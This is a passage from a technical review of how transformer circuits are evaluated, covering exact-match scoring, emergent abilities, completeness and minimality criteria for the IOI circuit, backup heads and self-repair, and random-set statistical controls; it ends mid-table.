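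The choice of score matters, for example, when a circuit always copies the string A B C D E, whatever the prompt asks for.

| Operation | Right answer | Tokens that a copy gets right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D E | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Echo (repeat the last symbol) | A B C D E E | 5 of 6 | 0% |
| Swap (exchange first and last) | E B C D A | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Reverse | E D C B A | 1 of 5 | 0% |
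| Shift (move the first to the end) | B C D E A | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Mondorf and colleagues measured how closely the copy circuit's token probabilities matched the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On swap prompts, the circuit scored 0.64 over all output tokens but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different answers. The score over all tokens alone would suggest that the copy circuit performs much of the swap task.

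The circuit may keep copying partly because of the replacement values used in ablation. The team replaced ablated components with their means over copy prompts, and used the same means when it tested the circuit on other operations. Every copy prompt contains the instruction to copy, so the means may carry that instruction into a swap prompt.

On their own tasks, the circuits came fairly close to the full model's exact match:

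| Operation | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 99.9% | 93% |
| Repeat (write the string twice) | 94.3% | 86% |
| Reverse | 98.9% | 96% |
| Swap | 99.6% | 94% |
| Shift | 99.2% | 95% |

Repeating a string has the lowest score in both columns. Its answers are twice as long as the input, so there are more places to make an error, though the operation may also be harder for other reasons.

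Short strings can also raise exact match on the wrong task. The swap circuit got 27% of reversal prompts right. For strings of two or three symbols, swapping the ends and reversing the string give the same result, so part of this score probably comes from strings of those lengths. Reporting exact match separately for each length would show how much.

The team also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every component that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task, but together they got 78% of echo prompts right. The repeat circuit scored 86% on its own task, but 0% once the team combined it with the swap circuit and used the means from swap prompts. Exact match would be 0% whether the combined circuit wrote the string once and stopped, which would make half of the tokens correct, or wrote something unrelated.

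A complete account of the task in the recall study needs both of its circuits, but these results suggest that combining their 240 connections might not give a circuit that produces both outputs.

### Different answers with the same meaning

Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In the box task of *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, "the peach and the watch" and "the watch and the peach" are equally correct, so the study scored only the first token.

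Another option is to accept any answer on a list, or to put the objects in alphabetical order before comparing. It then matters that the model writes its own answer. If the researcher supplies the tokens of one reference answer, a model that would list the objects in the other order gets the first object wrong and can't complete its own version.

An ablation can lower exact match just by changing how the model phrases its answers. Such a drop would not be evidence that the ablated heads find the right objects. Comparing exact match with a score that accepts equivalent answers distinguishes a change in wording from a loss of information.

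### How gradual changes can look like jumps

The same all-or-nothing rule is central to a debate about larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that the smaller models' scores don't predict it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many such jumps come from the choice of score. If the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, exact-match accuracy on a long answer can stay near zero and then rise steeply.

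Their example was arithmetic in the GPT-3 family of models (2020 to 2022). Exact match jumped on problems with longer answers. The jump disappeared when they instead used token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one.

The argument also applies to a circuit built by adding one group of heads at a time. Suppose each group raises accuracy at every position of a ten-token answer by ten percentage points, and errors are independent.

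| Groups of heads kept | Accuracy at each position | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The fifth group raises exact match by 65 points and the second by about two, although they contribute equally at each position. If the groups were added in a different order, whichever came last would produce the largest rise. If each of n positions has accuracy a and errors are independent, exact match is aⁿ. Its slope is n · aⁿ⁻¹, so when a is close to 1, a change of one point at each position changes exact match by about n points. A sudden rise in exact match is therefore weak evidence that the last heads added do something special.

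### Jumps that remain under graded scores

Several later studies accept that exact match can create jumps but dispute that it explains all of them. One objection is that a partial-credit score can rise smoothly without tracking progress towards a right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 differs by only one token but is wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match.

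*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar problem with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. This score can improve even when the model gets no better at telling right options from wrong ones. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has a better score, 0.75, although neither model uses the question. The paper also reports that some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous scores, once a model's training loss falls below a certain level.

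Daniels and colleagues' recall model is a useful test of this dispute because it is scored by squared error, which is continuous and has no threshold. The model gradually learned to predict the first sequence in a prompt, but its ability to resume a sequence from the label alone improved abruptly, after more than ten million training examples. Both abilities were measured by squared error, so the choice of score can't explain the difference.

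*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. Even so, exact match may be what matters in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a model's usefulness often depends on the all-or-nothing result, which may be hard to predict from a smoother score.

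One graded score keeps the strictness of exact match. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) takes the largest loss of any token in the correct answer, with the correct earlier tokens supplied:

E(x, y) = maxₜ [ −ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

If E is below ln 2, or about 0.69, every correct token has a probability above 50%, so a model that picks the most likely token must get the whole answer right. One badly predicted token is enough to make E high, whereas an average over many tokens could stay low. In the "2 * 5" example, E is 4.6, the loss on the token with a probability of 1%.

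The study used this score on models that had learned to add numbers and differed only in their random starting points. The models still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, so the all-or-nothing rule alone hadn't produced the division. For a circuit, the position where the maximum occurs is also worth recording. If it is nearly always the same token, the circuit probably lacks heads needed for that token. If the position varies, that suggests a more general loss of accuracy.

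## Necessity, completeness and minimality

A keep-only test can't show that researchers have found everything the model uses, whichever score they choose. The earlier toy model has two parallel sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one passes the test alone. We assume that each is a chain that fails if any of its heads is missing.

### The formal criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria to catch such errors. Let F be the average logit difference when only a given set of heads is running, M the set of all heads, C the circuit, and K a set of heads to knock out. M \ K means M without K.

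Completeness: | F(C \ K) − F(M \ K) | is small for every K ⊆ C

Minimality: for every head v in C, some K ⊆ C \ {v} makes | F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K) | large

Wang and colleagues call the quantity in the first formula the incompleteness score. In the toy model, let F be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong:

| Proposed circuit | Heads knocked out | Circuit | Model | Incompleteness score |
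|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | one head of C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | one head of C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | one head of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C₁ alone is incomplete, because removing heads from it can make the circuit fail at the task while the full model still succeeds. Together, C₁ and C₂ are complete and minimal. If K is all of C₂, removing K leaves only C₁, and then removing any head in C₁ takes F from 1 to 0. The same argument applies to the heads in C₂, with K as all of C₁.

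A thorough search over choices of K makes completeness harder to claim and minimality easier, because a single bad choice disproves completeness, while minimality requires only one good choice for each head.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) studied circuits of individual neurons in a small model trained on children's stories. It used "completeness" in its other sense, as a knock-out score. This score is the probability of the right token after ablating the circuit, divided by its probability in the full model, so 0 is ideal. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the full model's probability for "eat", and ablating those neurons left 20%.

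This score is closely related to Wang and colleagues' criterion in the case where K is the entire circuit. It detects the half of the toy model that C₁ leaves out, because the model still works after C₁ is knocked out. But it misses the second route if both routes depend on a shared head A and the proposed circuit consists of A and the first route. Knocking out the whole circuit removes A, so the model fails and the circuit looks complete. Knocking out only the first route reveals the second, because the model still has A and can use the second route.

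### How complete the IOI circuit is

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues couldn't test them all, so they chose subsets K to test using three methods. They also tested the simpler 13-head circuit, which has no backup or negative name movers.

| Choice of K | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random subsets | small gaps | model does much better than circuit |
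| One class of heads at a time | small gaps | model does much better than circuit |
| Ten sets from a greedy search | gaps of up to 3.09 | similarly large gaps |

The greedy search built each set head by head to make the gap as large as possible. Its largest gap was 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

The 13-head circuit was about as faithful as the larger one, so the keep-only test gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit, but the class-by-class test does. When the three name movers are knocked out of the full model, backup heads compensate and the logit difference falls by only 5%. The 13-head circuit has no backup heads, so the same knockout removes its main way of raising the right name's logit.

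The greedy result is harder to interpret. The search usually found sets that mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left them for future work. The circuit may lack components that matter only when unusual combinations of heads are removed, or removing those combinations may disrupt the remaining heads in ways that have little to do with normal processing. Either way, the 26-head circuit fails the criterion as written, which requires a small gap for every K. The greedy test also doesn't separate the 26-head circuit from the simpler one, so the evidence that it is more complete comes only from the two milder tests.

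### How minimal the IOI circuit is

For minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find a suitable K for each head. Removing the rest of the head's class first usually worked, but some heads needed a different choice. These are some of the results, in logit difference:

| Head tested | Class | Heads removed first | Before removing the head | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | −1.30 |
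| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | −1.15 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | −0.24 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 |

Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the heads are irrelevant, but that some contribute little. The backup heads mattered least individually, and exactly which ones were included made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

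The criterion uses the absolute value of the change, so a head also passes if removing it improves the score. This is appropriate for the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference in the intact model too. It is odder for head 9.6, because name movers are supposed to raise the right name's logit, yet removing 9.6 in this test raised the logit difference.

The criterion also doesn't define "large". A change of 1% is about 0.04, far smaller than the incompleteness gap of 3.09. Because K can be chosen freely, a head could pass such a low threshold through a small side effect. A stricter test would fix the threshold and the rule for choosing K in advance.

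### Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, a model's remaining components make up for the loss of another. Wang and colleagues discovered it in the IOI circuit while checking whether they had missed any name movers. After they knocked out the three they knew about, heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors. Part of the repair also came from the two negative name movers, which became less negative. One of them, 10.7, began to favour the right name.

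*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this handover in more detail, using its own prompts. Knocking out the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the knock-out was repeated with the backup heads frozen at their normal outputs to stop them responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. This is better evidence of repair than the rise in their contribution alone, because it shows that preventing the response makes the model worse.

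The cause of self-repair is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model and so encourages redundancy. Another contributor is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, rescaling amplifies what remains. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by holding the scaling factors at their normal values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling can't explain most of it.

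Backup heads create a problem for any method that tests heads one at a time. A simplified version of the paper's proof shows why. Let q be 1 if the name movers are running and 0 if they are ablated, and let b be the same for a backup head. Suppose the score is

y = q + (1 − q) · b

| | Backup running | Backup ablated | Effect of ablating the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers running | 1 | 1 | 0 |
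| Name movers ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient of y with respect to b, 1 − q, is also zero. A head that does nothing gives the same two results, so neither single-head ablation nor gradient attribution can distinguish it from the backup. The difference appears only after the name movers are removed.

### Finding backups with conditional ablation

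The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, called CoAx, measures each head's effect twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed. If S is the set of main heads, u a candidate and z_A the logits after ablating the set A, the candidate's score is

growth(u) = E( z_S − z_{S∪{u}} ) − E( z_∅ − z_{u} )

where E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)²

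Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. E is the variance of the change across the vocabulary. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, which wouldn't alter the model's predictions. A dormant backup scores high because its effect is small at first and large later. A head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

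With zero ablation, the method's AUC for finding GPT-2 small's backup heads was 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single-head ablation. More than half of the gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the name movers were removed. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an AUC of 0.758, because heads that were important all along also ranked highly.

The ranking is less accurate at the top than the AUC suggests. By the reference labels, only four of the top eight candidates are backup heads, and the top 20 include six of the eight known backup heads. Average precision is 0.557, against roughly 0.06 for a random ranking of 141 candidates. The method is useful for producing a short list, but its top eight candidates are not a reliable final answer.

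Those labels also favour methods that remove the name movers first, because Wang and colleagues did the same before identifying the backup heads by their direct effect on the logits. A ranking based on the change in that direct effect, which is very close to their procedure, had an AUC of 0.971.

The freezing experiment provides a check that doesn't depend on the labels. After the name movers were removed, freezing the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while freezing the known backup heads lowered it by 0.57. Some of the heads counted as errors may therefore take part in the repair.

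The proof covers only scores that examine each head separately. Relationships between heads in the intact model can still reveal likely backups. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers reached an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation.

CoAx also requires the researcher to already know the main heads, and the evidence for it is weaker beyond the name movers. Its scores agreed with a freezing-based measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

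### Single and group knock-outs

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found a large difference between the effects of removing heads separately and together. The model had 51 million parameters and 128 heads, and was trained on children's stories. Some stories contained a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a secret code, one of 512 possible words, given earlier in the passage.

Xu selected four heads in the first layer by tracking how many independent directions each head's output covered across prompts. For these four, the number rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task, which suggested that their output had begun to depend on the codeword. Xu then set their outputs to zero:

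| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| All sixteen in the layer | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by a total of 0.366, but removing them together lowered it by 0.692. Single knock-outs alone would have identified head 15 as important and head 3 as nearly irrelevant. The group result shows that accuracy depends on the set, but not that every head in it is necessary. Comparing the drop from removing the other three heads with the drop from removing all four would test whether head 3 adds anything, as the minimality criterion requires.

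Xu describes the result as redundancy. Backup behaviour could explain it, but so could the threshold in accuracy. If each head adds to the logit of the right codeword, losing one head may leave that codeword on top, while losing four pushes it below a competitor. The combined drop in accuracy could then exceed the sum of the separate drops even if no head compensated for another. Measuring the logit difference in each condition would help distinguish the two explanations.

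Ablating the four heads raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 1.706 to 1.823. Ablating all sixteen heads in the layer raised it to 3.963, but lowered task accuracy only slightly further. A knock-out test should therefore also measure general performance, since removing enough of any model will break the task.

A successful knock-out can leave part of a mechanism undiscovered, as happened in a second model trained from a different random starting point. Xu's method selected four heads in that model's last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. But ablating first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15, which were selected in the first model, cut it to 0.251. Both sets were necessary for the second model's full performance, but the method had selected only one.

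### Four heads in Gemma 4

Knock-out and keep-only tests can also disagree in the other direction, as *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) found with 192 heads in six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun kept the weights of these layers fixed and trained small linear layers to feed in strings of bits and read out answers. The four tasks were copying a string, recalling an item associated with a cue, adding binary numbers, and predicting a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule.

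Four heads were among those that attended most strongly to matching words in English text, and each was also one of the two most damaging heads to ablate on at least one of the bit tasks. Bektursun then tested the four as a group, measuring error as the share of bits predicted wrongly. Guessing gives an error of 0.50.

| Task | All 192 heads | Without the four | Only the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
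| Associative recall | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Addition and the cellular automaton | 0.27 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.50 |

On three tasks, the model needed the four heads but couldn't do the task with them alone. On associative recall, they were also insufficient, but the model barely needed them, although the paper's original ranking had identified one of them, head 27.2, as the most important for that task. Bektursun attributes this discrepancy to differences between training runs, because newly trained linear layers can use different heads in the same fixed section.

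We can learn little from the keep-only result about what the four heads contribute, because keeping four random heads, or none at all, also gave errors close to 0.50. When 188 of 192 heads are set to zero, even heads with a real role may receive no useful input. Adding heads back in groups until performance recovers would show which others the four depend on.

A further experiment on associative recall replaced the output of head 27.2 with its output from another prompt. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.56, a much larger drop than zeroing all four heads caused. The model's output matched the other prompt's answer only about half the time, which is chance, so the head is involved in the computation but doesn't carry the answer on its own. The larger drop may also reflect what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which a replacement does harm by supplying false information. If so, the model can be sensitive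 to the head's output without needing it.

### Objections to the criteria

In a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván argue that the formal criteria don't always match the ordinary meaning of "complete" and "minimal". In their main example, a model adds the outputs of three components. Component A performs the task by itself, while the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Zero-ablating only one of these two makes the total wrong.

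| Components kept | Performance | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| A | 1 | yes | yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | no | yes |
| −1, +1 | 0 | no | no |

The full model counts as minimal even though two of its three components are useless for the task, because the criterion tests one component at a time and removing either constant alone greatly reduces performance. The circuit containing A and +1 also counts as minimal, although removing +1 would raise its performance from 0 to 1 and make it complete. This circuit is incomplete because it has an extra component, whereas people normally understand an incomplete circuit as one that lacks something.

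Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how researchers divide up the model. If they treat −1 and +1 as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal. Dividing heads into smaller parts, or testing connections instead of heads, could therefore turn a non-minimal circuit into a minimal one.

This example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace the output of a component that always outputs −1 with −1, so ablating it has no effect and the criterion correctly classifies it as unnecessary. The problem returns if the two outputs vary from prompt to prompt but still cancel, because mean-ablating one leaves the other's variation in the total. How often heads in trained language models cancel this completely is an open question, though the name movers and negative name movers have opposite effects on the output.

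Niels and Iván's second objection concerns the case where K is empty. The completeness formula then becomes | F(C) − F(M) |, the basic test of faithfulness, so any unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete, and the score doesn't indicate which problem it has. The test also only removes heads from the circuit and never adds outside heads to see whether they improve it, which someone looking for missing parts would want to know.

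They also point out that the criterion requires a circuit to include all backup heads, and consider this a choice that one can argue for or against. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the circuit. An account of how the model handles ordinary prompts should leave out a completely dormant backup head, because it does nothing on those prompts. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour, or predict what the model will do after an edit, needs to know about it. Whether an account of ordinary prompts should include GPT-2 small's backup heads is less clear, because they contribute a little even when the name movers are intact.

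### Possible replacements

Niels and Iván propose testing minimality for every subset of a circuit instead of every head. A natural way to formalize this is to require that for each non-empty set V ⊆ C, some K ⊆ C \ V makes | F(C \ (K ∪ V)) − F(C \ K) | large. In their example, removing −1 and +1 together never changes performance, whatever else is missing, so the full model fails the test, as it should. The toy model with two parallel circuits still passes. The drawback is the number of tests, since each head can belong to V, to K or to neither, which gives 3²⁶ combinations (about 2.5 trillion) for the IOI circuit. Researchers would have to sample them, and a sample can miss the only group that fails the test.

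*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a completeness score that avoids counting a lack of faithfulness twice. It measures how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed, then compares the losses:

D(C) = | [F(M) − F(M \ S)] − [F(C) − F(C \ S)] |

A circuit that is always 0.46 below the model would have a D of zero, because the constant gap cancels. The paper applied this to the IOI circuit without its backups and to several expanded versions:

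| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Without backup heads | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.499 |
| IOI circuit as documented | 0.300 |
| With the top eight heads from CoAx added | 0.236 |
| With the eight heads whose effects were largest after removing the name movers | 0.181 |

The last circuit has the lowest D, but a circuit can match the model's response to one knock-out without containing the right heads. The researchers knocked out each group of eight together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from knocking out the known backups. The last group was off by 1.71, random heads by 1.24 and the CoAx group by 0.99. D also covers only one choice of K, so it is a much narrower test than Wang and colleagues' criterion.

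A different approach is to improve the search, so that fewer parallel routes go missing in the first place. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides the ways in which signals combine into three types, named after logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums their contributions. The paper finds that existing discovery methods recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. It proposes combining noising (corrupting a clean run) with denoising (restoring a corrupted one). The following table shows why this helps when a gate has two inputs:

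| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output fails | output still fails |
| OR | output still succeeds | output succeeds |
| ADDER | output falls partway | output rises partway |

Noising misses the inputs of an OR gate, and denoising misses those of an AND gate. Using both methods finds the inputs of either gate and indicates which type is present. The paper also considers adding a completeness score directly to the search, but rejects this because the score doesn't work with greedy methods and wouldn't separate the three gate types.

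The combination should find both halves of the toy model, because restoring either sub-circuit is enough to produce the right answer. A fully dormant backup head is harder to find. The main heads perform the task in a clean run, so the backup's stored output contains no useful signal and restoring it doesn't help. Finding such a head still requires removing the main heads first and measuring what changes.

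## Random head sets, statistical tests and new prompts

A set of heads can score well for reasons that have little to do with which heads it contains. Keeping a large share of a model's heads preserves many tasks to some degree, and ablating a large share damages most of them. In the jet classifier, 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well as the six that Rai and Ganguly selected. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know how other sets score on the same test and whether the result holds on prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

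### Random sets of the same size

The simplest control is to draw random sets with as many heads as the proposed circuit and test each one with the same prompts, score and ablation method.

Matching the number of heads isn't always enough, because a head's layer also affects how much damage removing it can do. A change in layer 0 reaches every later layer, while a change in the last layer reaches only the output. If a proposed circuit lies in layer 0 and the random sets come from the whole model, removing the circuit may do more damage just because of its position. In a layer-matched control, each random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit.

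Li and colleagues studied how Pythia-410M responds to the number of Bs and Cs in a prompt, selecting heads separately for four orderings of the letters. Zeroing the selected heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, while zeroing layer-matched random sets removed 2.0% to 6.9% on average. Neither the number of heads nor their layers can explain a gap that large.

### From a comparison to a p-value

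If c of B random sets do at least as well as the proposed set, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the proposed set as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. The lowest p can be is 0.01 with 99 random sets and 1/6, or about 0.17, with five.

Some studies report a z-score instead:

z = (score of the proposed set − average score of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets' scores

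The p-value and z-score can lead to very different conclusions. For the jet classifier, p is 9/201, or 0.045, but z is only (0.953 − 0.869)/0.125, or 0.67. If the random scores followed a normal distribution, a z-score of 0.67 would mean that about 25% of random sets did better. The actual share was 4%, because a few very poor sets increased the standard deviation. The p-value needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires many more random sets.

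A low p-value means that random sets of heads rarely score as high as the chosen set. It isn't the probability that the circuit claim is wrong, and it can be misleading if the researcher found the heads by searching for a high score.

### Choosing and scoring heads on the same prompts

Suppose a model has 100 heads and none of them matters for a task. On a small sample of prompts, each head still has a measured effect, which is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher picks the five heads with the largest effects and calls them a circuit.

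| Heads | Average effect on the same prompts | Expected average on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Five random heads | 0 ± 0.45 | 0 |
| The top five | about 2.0 | 0 |

On the original prompts, the top five heads have a z-score of about 4.5 against random sets of five. If the heads' effects are additive, these five also beat every other possible set of five, because the researcher chose the heads with the largest effects on those prompts. Testing more random sets wouldn't reveal this selection bias, since the researcher searched for the proposed set but not for the random ones.

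One solution is to choose the heads on some prompts and score them on others, but the new prompts have to differ in substance. In three of the four orderings that Li and colleagues used, the letter counts determine the whole prompt, so their separate evaluation batches repeated the prompts used to select the heads.

Heads selected by comparing 50 Bs with 150 Bs were also tested on three new pairs of counts, where they removed between 61% and 84% of the effect. They were less reliable when the order of the letters changed. With eight heads per set, the score for reproducing the effect in another ordering ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

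A harder test used ordinary language. Each prompt contained 16 reports about an item, such as whether it was open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. The full model was right 77.2% of the time. Li and colleagues then ablated three kinds of eight-head sets:

| How the eight heads were chosen | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the reports task itself | 15.2 points |
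| On letter prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the answers | 8.2 points |
| At random, matched by layer | 0.8 points |

The heads found with the letter prompts clearly matter for the new task, although the search never used a report. It is less clear why, and Li and colleagues caution that these heads might weigh the evidence in both tasks or only help to write "yes" or "no".

### Repeating the search on shuffled data

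Another solution is to repeat the whole search on data in which the effect is absent, so that the comparison sets benefit from selection too. Li and colleagues call this a selection-matched null. They applied it to prompts with the letters in random order, which came in pairs with a high and a low number of Bs:

1. Swap the labels "high" and "low" within each pair with a probability of one half.
2. Rank all 384 heads again, shortlist 192, test those individually and keep 48.
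3. Build a new set of up to 12 heads from those 48.
4. Score the new set on separate pairs whose labels have also been shuffled.

They did this 99 times, and no shuffled search did as well as the real one, so p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 repetitions allow. The 95% confidence interval for the share of shuffled searches that would do as well is 0 to 3.7%. Li and colleagues couldn't use the test on the other three orderings, because each has only one distinct pair of prompts.

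The p-value makes the result look like stronger evidence about the heads than it is. The statistic measures, in logits, how much of the model's response to the letter count the heads account for, so it can't exceed that response. Shuffling the labels brings the average response close to zero, so every shuffled search gets a low score. A mediocre set of heads might therefore also pass the test if the full model responds consistently to the count. The layer-matched random sets are better evidence that these particular heads matter.

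### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the claims about sufficiency, necessity and minimality into five statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement assumed to be true unless the data make it implausible. For the first three tests in the table, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. Passing the other two requires rejecting the null hypothesis.

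| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | A measure of dependence between the two lists of scores |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one more than 90% of the time | Share of irrelevant connections with a smaller effect |
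| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of 100 random circuits that are less faithful |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of 100 random knock-outs that do less damage |

The independence test checks whether the rest of the model still has information about the task. Shi and colleagues compute the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffle one list many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. A circuit can fail this test even if the rest of the model can't do the task. In IOI, for example, a general preference for common names could affect both lists.

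The minimality test needs connections that are known to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues create them by adding a random path to the circuit. They then remove one of the new connections and measure the change in score. This provides a definition of a "large" change, which Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion lacks, but it assumes that the random paths are irrelevant.

They tested six circuits. Two are from Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and the induction circuit is from a small attention-only model.

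| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |

The published results for the Python documentation circuit conflict. The main text lists it as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's connections had a significant effect.

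None of the four circuits from trained models came close to passing the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3–10%. However, this test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, while one that scored 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass.

A circuit can also pass because the test used too few prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 35% of prompts. With 20 prompts, this result is compatible with a true share of 40%, so the circuit passes, but with 1,000 prompts it no longer is, and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

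Removing connections in order, starting with those that mattered least, showed how far the IOI and later-year circuits were from minimal. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the later-year circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did better against random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model, and the other two passed at 30%. Because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential connection, these results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If 44 connections were essential and a random circuit included each with 90% probability, it would contain all 44 only about 1% of the time.

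All four circuits also passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from outside the proposed circuit, but the Python documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Strangely, for IOI and the later-year task, knocking out the circuit took the model further from its normal behaviour than knocking out the entire model. This happened with replacements from paired prompts but not with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

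### Five matched controls and three scores

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used random controls to test groups of heads that an algorithm had found without being given a task. The algorithm groups heads that tend to focus their attention on the same examples. Such heads may work together, or they may just respond to the same feature of the text.

For each group, Xu set the heads' outputs to zero and did the same with five random sets of equal size. A group passes this "closure" test if zeroing it raises the loss, lowers accuracy and lowers the correct token's logit, with at least one of these changes well outside the random results. To pass, it also needs at most one of the five random sets to raise the loss as much as the group does.

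| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Random sets | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
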